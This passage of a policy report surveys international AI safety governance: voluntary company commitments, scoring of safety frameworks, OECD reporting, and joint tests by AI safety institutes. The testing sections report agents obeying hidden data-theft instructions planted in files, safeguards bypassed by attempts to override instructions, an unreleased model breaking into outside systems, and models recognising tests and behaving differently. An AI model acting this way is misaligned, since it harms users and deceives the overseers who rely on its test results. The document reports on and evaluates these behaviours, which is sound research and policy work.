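The first version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so it didn't apply to the next release from a company still catching up with GPT-4. The September version sensibly corrected this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later revoked his predecessor's order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

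The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that Britain then asked developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct with 11 actions that October. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks, watch for flaws and misuse after release, report on capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, publish their risk policies, secure their models, label AI-generated content, research safety, work on major world problems, help write technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. All eight White House commitments have counterparts in this list, which adds the risk policies, the technical standards and the data protection.

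Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, separately from the governments' declarations there, and four more joined later. The twenty include three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax, so the commitments are one of the few safety texts with signatories from both leading AI countries.

| | White House, July 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
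|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 16 companies by July 2024 | Nobody had to sign | 20 companies |
| Content | 8 commitments | 11 actions | 8 commitments |
| Main addition | Testing by outsiders, security for model weights | Risk policies, standards, data protection | Risk thresholds and a promise to stop |
| Evidence owed to the public | Reports on capabilities and limits | Voluntary reports since 2025 | A published safety framework |

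### What the Seoul signatories promised

Each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy archive, requires each framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company must explain how it chose these thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and it may continue only if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards can do this, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

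The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, calls promises of this kind if-then commitments. In an invented example, a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if more than 10 out of 100 biology students can use it to write a workable plan for growing a deadly virus. In the first test, 18 succeed. The developer adds filters that block such requests and repeats the test with students who try to get round them. This time 4 succeed, so the developer may release the model. If 12 had succeeded, the developer would have had to improve the filters or withhold the model. The developer would also need a rule on security, because a thief who copied the model's weights could remove the filters.

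The developer picked the number 10 itself. If it had picked 30, the first test result would have been good enough, and the developer would have kept its promise without adding any filters. The Seoul text says companies should define thresholds with input from their home governments, but only "as appropriate". The text also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders can argue that it has nothing to report.

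Common thresholds would remove much of this freedom, but they are hard to set. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion in which participants pointed out that frontier models keep changing, that there is little data on past accidents, and that a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to estimate the risk easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The reply is partly fair, but risk is easier to estimate for a reactor, which has one main way of failing badly.

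### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

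The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple got 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, one of the promises that matter most for AI safety. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be higher than 21 percent.

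A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with good security might reasonably keep the details private. Some promises also fitted some companies badly, since several signatories mainly use other companies' models and have few model weights of their own to protect.

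The high scores need to be read just as carefully. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no sound or image models. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum on information sharing, because all had joined a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute test their models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

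The study measures public evidence of compliance, not whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent and the other ten 41 percent, but the six are also among the largest developers and already had most of the relevant staff. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after they sign, partly to show whether they changed anything. This would take little work, and the next government to collect promises should ask for it when companies sign.

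### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the 20 signatories have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese companies, as having failed to honour the commitment. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models, treats two of the eight slightly more favourably. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document is a plan for managing severe risks from frontier models.

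*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. It uses 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: how a company finds risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. Each framework is scored from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider").

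| Signatories | Framework | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Published before Seoul, revised since | 34%, 33%, 20% |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere | Published after Seoul | 24%, 21%, 18%, 18%, 16%, 16%, 11%, 10%, 8% |
| IBM, Samsung | Related document only | Not scored |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | Not scored |

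The median score was 18 percent. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so the AI companies' own best practices are a better benchmark than a perfect score. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning. Almost none had a procedure for finding kinds of risk that nobody had thought of yet. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing how they would decide whether to stop.

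Other raters reach different results because they also counted research and published test results, while Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The ranking in the middle of the table is therefore not very reliable, but the general finding that the frameworks are vague seems well supported, since the team published the quotation behind every score.

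Three of the twelve companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can have led to nine at most. Those nine average 16 percent, compared with 29 percent for the three earlier ones. Some companies may have written a framework because of the summit, but the better frameworks came mostly from developers that had started on their own.

A company can also write good commitments and then behave poorly. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded its thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

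### How the promises changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. First, the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is available before they finish. Second, governments had been slow to act and become less interested in safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as stopping the best-equipped foreign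 intelligence services from stealing a model, may be impossible for any company without outside help.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another argument, that a company that pauses alone loses ground to less careful rivals. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. A company that must pay for expensive safeguards or stop work when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Every framework in which developers evaluate their own models has this problem, and the obvious remedy is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

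The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models the company uses only internally. Outsiders review these reports only in limited circumstances.

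Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and the policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear other companies will use it as an excuse.

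Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds. It is hard to say whether version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy breaks that promise, because the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, and Anthropic did both. If drafters want companies to promise to stop, they should exclude that promise from any clause that lets signatories revise their methods.

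OpenAI had already made its own promises conditional. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that in 2025 the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause has some merit, because a rival that knows OpenAI will respond in kind gains no lasting lead by skipping safeguards. Arms control agreements often work this way. But this requires all the serious competitors to take part, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul. If enough companies make their promises conditional, one careless company outside the group could release them all.

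The best example of a company actually stopping came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards for such a model even during development.

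The pause is roughly what an if-then commitment should produce. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident, and might have paused without any framework. It was also preparing a new version of the framework, so outsiders could not be sure which rules OpenAI would use to decide when to resume training.

Frequent revision is a problem in itself. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Some revision is healthy, because a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would be a poor guide to models that work alone for days. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their promises without a clear justification. When a company doesn't list its changes, outsiders have to compare the versions line by line. A threshold that disappears or rises shortly before or after a model reaches it is a warning sign.

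Some of these promises now have legal backing. The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign its safety chapter to have a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. California's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a promise to "consider" something is hard to break.

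Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by writing a second document. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with one for California and the EU, and kept practices that go beyond the law in its older framework. Regulators should find out which of each company's two documents contains the promises they can enforce.

### The G7 reporting framework

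Companies do not sign the Hiroshima code, so the G7 needed another way to find out whether they followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers agreed to develop a monitoring mechanism with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

A participating organisation must come from a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from another country that adheres to the OECD recommendation. It answers 39 questions in seven sections, which cover finding risks, managing risks and securing systems, transparency, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers, analyses them together, and encourages organisations to update their reports every year. Nobody checks at any stage whether the answers match what the organisation does.

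In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first round for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. They read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed some of the people involved. The survey went out through LinkedIn and mailing lists, so it mostly reached people who already followed the subject. Even so, about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail.

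Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers of AI, six as users, and the rest as both. A customer comparing how thoroughly two companies test their models would usually find that they had answered different questions.

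Bogen and colleagues blame the questions for some of this. Many take the form "Does your organisation do X?", which companies can answer with a yes and a paragraph of description. Few reports included numbers such as error rates, and most did not separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than small ones and linked to their other documents. A company can later change a linked page, which also changes its report.

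If a company says "We conduct extensive red-teaming before release," that could mean anything from two employees testing the model for an afternoon to fifty specialists testing it for three months. A useful answer would be that 20 people spent six weeks attacking the model and found 35 ways around its safeguards, 4 of which were still open at release. Readers could compare those figures with another company's, or with the same company's a year later, and an auditor could check whether they were true.

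Organisations told researchers that writing a report helped them clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design the questionnaire submitted a report.

Bogen and colleagues recommend a minimum level of detail, a mix of open and structured questions, and a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor has checked. They also suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI or fund it. That is perhaps the most useful suggestion, because it gives companies that want government contracts a commercial reason to report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since moved to Amazon, but the study is critical of large developers.

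The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it at its ministerial meeting on 2 June. It now has separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications and organisations that only use AI, which should make answers within each group easier to compare. It is also simpler for small companies and covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The OECD's announcement does not mention any independent checks.

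According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version. They include Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with the Paris transport operator RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. The list does not include Anthropic and Google, which both reported in the first round, or Meta and xAI, though any of them could still report. Mistral's pledge is welcome because the company has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

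The OECD counted 25 reports in the first round, so participation may well double. That would help with responsible AI, because a retailer's software can treat people unfairly even if the retailer never trained a model. The total hardly matters for AI safety, where one detailed report from a frontier developer that hasn't submitted one would be more useful than another 50 from companies that use its models. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis. If that analysis again describes policies and contains hardly any test results, the revision will have made the reports easier to write but not more informative.

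### Scoring the governments

G7 governments also make promises on AI. The G7 Research Group, made up of students and scholars at the University of Toronto, has checked the G7's promises every year since 1996. It picks some of the commitments from each summit and looks for public evidence of what each member did about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

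An invented agreement with nine members shows how to read the result. Five members comply fully, three partially and one not at all:

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 9 = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

(0.44 + 1) / 2 = 0.72, or 72 percent

Only five of the nine members, or 56 percent, complied fully and one failed, so the score of 72 percent is not the share of members that complied. Four full and five partial scores would give the same result with no failures, and an agreement that every member had only begun to carry out would still score 50 percent. The score also counts every member equally, so a safety agreement could score 72 percent and achieve almost nothing if the member that failed was the only one with a frontier developer.

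van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, cover 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The seven countries and the EU averaged +0.61, or 80 percent, by June 2026. Two of the 20 were about AI. On helping small and medium-sized companies adopt it, six members got +1 and Japan and the United States got 0, which comes to +0.75, or 88 percent. On using AI in energy systems the average was the same, with Japan and the United Kingdom on 0.

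These scores are good, but the promises are easy to keep. Nearly every rich country already subsidises technology for small companies, so a government could comply without the G7. Neither commitment requires anyone to make AI safer. Shamir and Khullar (2025) observed at the time, in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the summit.

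Compliance over a longer period is similar. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit, reports 97 percent compliance with the G7's digital commitments for 2023 and 94 percent for 2024, compared with an average of 74 percent since 1975. In the same volume, Scott reports that AI made up more than 85 percent of the technology commitments in 2024 and about two-thirds of a record 70 in 2025. The G7 is promising more about AI than it used to and keeping most of the promises that the researchers check. As with treaties, the scores may be high only because the promises were shallow.

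### The OECD guidance and its complaints procedure

None of these arrangements gives outsiders a way to file a complaint. An older OECD procedure does, and in February 2026 the OECD linked it to AI in the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means the work a company does to find and deal with the harm its business may cause. The guidance combines the AI principles with the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which are voluntary standards from 1976 on matters such as labour, human rights and the environment.

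The OECD sets out six steps for companies that develop, supply or use AI. A food delivery company whose software suspends couriers' accounts might follow them like this:

1. It makes responsible conduct part of its policies and gives a manager the job of overseeing the software.
2. It looks for harm and finds that the software often suspends couriers who lose their phone signal, because it mistakes the gap for fraud.
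3. It stops automatic suspensions and has the supplier correct the fault.
4. It counts wrongful suspensions each month to see whether the correction works.
5. It tells the couriers and the public what went wrong and what it has done.
6. It restores the accounts and pays the couriers for the work they lost.

Most of the frameworks in this section would take the company about as far as the fourth step. The OECD says other frameworks are weakest on remedies and on consulting the people affected. The guidance also shows which provisions of other AI frameworks correspond to each step, so a company can reuse work it has already done. AusNCP reported that an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance would follow in mid-2026.

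OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had lobbied for stronger guidance than the OECD produced. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes the guidance as useful but disappointing, because it does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. Companies that have to identify the risks themselves may well overlook the inconvenient ones.

The complaints procedure is part of the guidelines for multinational enterprises. Every government that follows them runs an office called a National Contact Point, and these offices have heard complaints since 2000, according to the OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026). The *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*, a guide for complainants, explains that a complaint can be brought against a company that operates or has its headquarters in a country that follows the guidelines. The procedure therefore covers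 American frontier developers. China does not follow the guidelines, so the procedure covers a Chinese developer only through its business in a country that does.

If the delivery company refused to pay, the couriers' union could complain to the contact point, which would first decide whether the case deserved further examination. UK NCP's *Initial assessment* of a complaint about a bank lists the criteria, including whether the complainant has a real interest in the matter, whether there is evidence for the complaint, and whether the company's activities are linked to the harm. The British office noted in that case that the bank had given a convincing account of its due diligence. A company that has followed the six steps and kept records would also have evidence of its due diligence to present.

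Accepting a case is not a finding against the company, as the British office stressed in its *Initial assessment* (UK NCP, 2026) of a climate charity's complaint about British Airways. An office that accepts a case normally offers to mediate. If the two sides cannot agree, the office publishes a statement, often with recommendations, but it cannot fine the company or order it to pay anyone.

The couriers may still benefit, because a company that sells to the public dislikes an official statement that it ignored its own workers. The procedure works much less well for frontier AI. A complaint can concern harm that has not yet happened, but the complainant needs evidence, and most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company. Cases also tend to take a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times.

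## Sharing tests and scientific evidence

Most governments have little evidence of what an unreleased model might do. They need that evidence to agree on what developers must do, and later if they want to check that a rival country's developers are complying. To get it, several governments have set up AI safety institutes since 2023, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They have also asked scientists to review the research together.

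### Why this is easier than agreeing on rules

A joint test, like a comparison table, requires no new law. Engineers in London and Singapore can run it on the same model without agreeing on what fairness means. Each side also benefits immediately. An institute with a good test of models' hacking ability can trade it for another institute's expertise in Japanese or Kiswahili, and its country's citizens are safer if foreign developers also find dangerous flaws.

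The Cold War provides an encouraging precedent. In the late 1970s, European states on both sides of the Iron Curtain began to measure air pollution jointly, when they agreed on little else. In 1985, many of them promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent.

Sceptics can reply that tests do not determine what developers or governments do. If institutes in two countries both find that a new model can break into an electricity company's network, the developer can still release it in most countries, and each government can still choose to do nothing. Governments may also present joint research as a substitute for rules they do not want. Shared results could also make an AI race between countries worse, if a government learns that a rival's model is further ahead than it thought.

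This criticism is fair, but rules are not much use without tests either. A treaty that requires developers to test their AI models for weapons knowledge needs a method whose results all parties accept, and governments have only recently begun to work on one.

### The institutes and their network

Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in NIST. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. Most of these institutes cannot block a model's release, and they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

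The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. The AI Office represents the EU and is unusual among the members because it now also enforces a law. The network's mission statement described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

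In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the network's new name as a new focus on the science of measurement, and names Britain as its coordinator.

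The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, but a network devoted to measurement has less reason to say when a measurement is alarming. The network's first guidance, which members completed in July 2026, covers how to choose a test, run it and compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance without mentioning what result should stop a release.

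The two largest institutes have done more outside the network than within it. The American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. American testing continued after the change of government. Live in the Future's *The Government Will Test Every Major AI Model Before Release* reported that CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but that they did not cover Meta, whose Llama models have had more than a billion downloads.

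China does not belong to the network. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing research bodies and describes itself as a counterpart to the institutes. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities were building their own test for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. China is also preparing a separate organisation for AI cooperation with 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Other countries can still test many Chinese models because the developers publish the weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. But published weights do not show what a developer is still building or how it tests its models before release.

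### The first joint test: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released, to see whether three competent teams would get the same results. They used three public tests: school maths problems, questions about a text, and general knowledge in 14 languages. The tests were too easy to reveal anything dangerous. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* shows that the teams got different results.

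| Team | School maths | Questions about a text | Instructions for the text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The gap in maths came mostly from a technical fault, which the teams traced to two settings by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. One setting was how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text. If a program looks for a number after the word "Answer", it will mark "So Anna has 18 apples left" as wrong even if 18 is correct. The other was the limit on the length of a response, which can cut a model off before it reaches its conclusion. Before the correction, the model's measured error rate was almost three times as high in the Singaporean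 test as in the American one.

On the text questions, the American team recorded a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's because it had spent more time writing instructions that would get the best out of the model. The gap reflected a difference in method, not a fault. Both teams published margins of error of less than half a point, but these covered only random variation and left out the choice of method, which was the largest source of difference.

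Only the American team ran the language test. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

### The second: safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged every answer, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments.

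The human checkers found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and their safeguards against attempts to trick them were the weakest. On privacy, though, they did worse in English than in several other languages.

The automated judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. For one model, the Japanese team checked 400 answers in Japanese and found 81 unacceptable. The judge had flagged 41 of them and passed the other 40, so a government that relied on the judge alone would have thought the model about half as harmful as it was. The judge often passed answers because they began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. In a French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret refused to reveal it, but added that it was not "Delta012". The judge rated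 the secret as safe even though the answer contained the password.

People also disagreed, sometimes for good reasons. One prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so copying the poem is legal there. In Britain the copyright lasts until the end of 2035, so the same answer could be acceptable in one country but not in the other.

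A second part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking skills, partly in Japanese and Korean. This time the institutes agreed on the instructions in advance, so they had much less work reconciling the results afterwards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating any of the results as evidence that a model is fit for release.

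### The third: agents that act

In July 2025 the network published tests of AI agents with tools for tasks such as sending emails or moving money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data.

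The agents behaved acceptably in only 46 percent and 23 percent of cases on average. Agents may be far more dangerous than chatbots, but comparing these results with the second exercise does not establish that, because the models and tasks were different. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it could not use the tools.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The agents resisted some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents had not understood the instructions well enough to obey them, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A government that approved a model based on such a score might find its approval out of date after the next upgrade.

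Some agents also noticed that the test was artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, but advised people to use such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good score may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly released models on hacking puzzles. They found several ways in which the test itself affected the score:

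- One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.
- Faults such as missing files or broken connections appeared in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's.
- More randomness in the answers lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's, probably because other settings already limited how random the second model could be.

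The detailed results show that randomness affected Model E, but the summary of findings names Model F instead. An official who read only the summary would choose the wrong settings for both.

### When one country can rely on another's tests

Suppose three governments had agreed to stop the release of any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. If Llama had received the same scores on that test as it did on the questions about a text, the United States would have stopped its release while Britain and Singapore allowed it, and all three would have followed the agreement.

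An agreement therefore has to settle the test method as well as the limit on the score. The score that counts should usually be the highest credible one for a dangerous ability and the lowest for a safeguard, because an attacker will also try many ways of getting what they want from a model. The country relying on the result also needs the settings, the code and the model's full answers, and should be able to rerun part of the test. The three teams needed the code and answers to find the fault in the maths test.

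Tests and their results are harder to share when they concern weapons. A published test of biological knowledge could help a criminal, and developers could train their models to pass it. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members had not settled what evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since proposed being open about aims and methods while withholding the dangerous details. That would suit public reports, but a government that relies on the result needs to see those details in confidence. Britain might share them with the United States, but the United States seems very unlikely to share them with China.

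Many governments would also struggle to repeat a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of each institute's part in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The record contains no instance of Kenya or Canada running a model, though it does not show whether they wanted to. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the teams used hacking tests that its institute had adapted.

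Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would be slower, but a country that has run a test itself can judge another country's test much better. They also found no joint exercise published between July 2025 and October 2026, a long gap in a field where models change every few months. Almost all the models in the three exercises had downloadable weights, so the network has shown that its members can compare methods, but not that they would trust each other's assessment of an unreleased frontier model.

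### Two scientific assessments

Governments have also commissioned two reviews of the wider evidence, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it and Britain provides the staff. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The first edition covered the risks of general-purpose AI broadly, including effects on jobs, privacy and the environment. The second, in February 2026, focused more on risks from the most capable systems. It warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, a problem the institutes had also met with their agents. China supported both editions, while the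 United States nominated an expert for the first but declined to back the second.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a more formal mandate. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the secretary-general had proposed. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No country may have more than two members, and according to the United Nations, the members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. They are to review existing research every year without prescribing policy. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented the panel's first results at a United Nations briefing.

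The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, less than five months after the panel's members were appointed and in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel found that more than 40 frameworks and guidelines for AI already exist, but that hardly anyone tests whether they work and AI companies still run many safety assessments themselves. The panel called for more independent testing and common standards, which comes fairly close to prescribing policy.

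Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, but they don't do this for either AI review. Skipping this step makes the reviews faster to produce and keeps diplomats from deleting awkward findings. It also makes the findings easier for governments to dismiss later, because they never approved them.

The International AI Safety Report sets out competing views where experts disagree, and Yoshua Bengio and its other writers have the final say over the text. On loss of control, for example, the first edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is an honest account of the disagreement, but any government can cite whichever view supports what it already wanted to do.

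Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) says that the UN panel's 40 members wrote their report jointly. Joint authorship gives a finding more weight, but it also favours sentences that nobody would dispute. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the report, gives its bottom line as "AI is neither inherently good nor bad." Bengio helped to lead both reviews, so where they agree, they do not count as two independent opinions.

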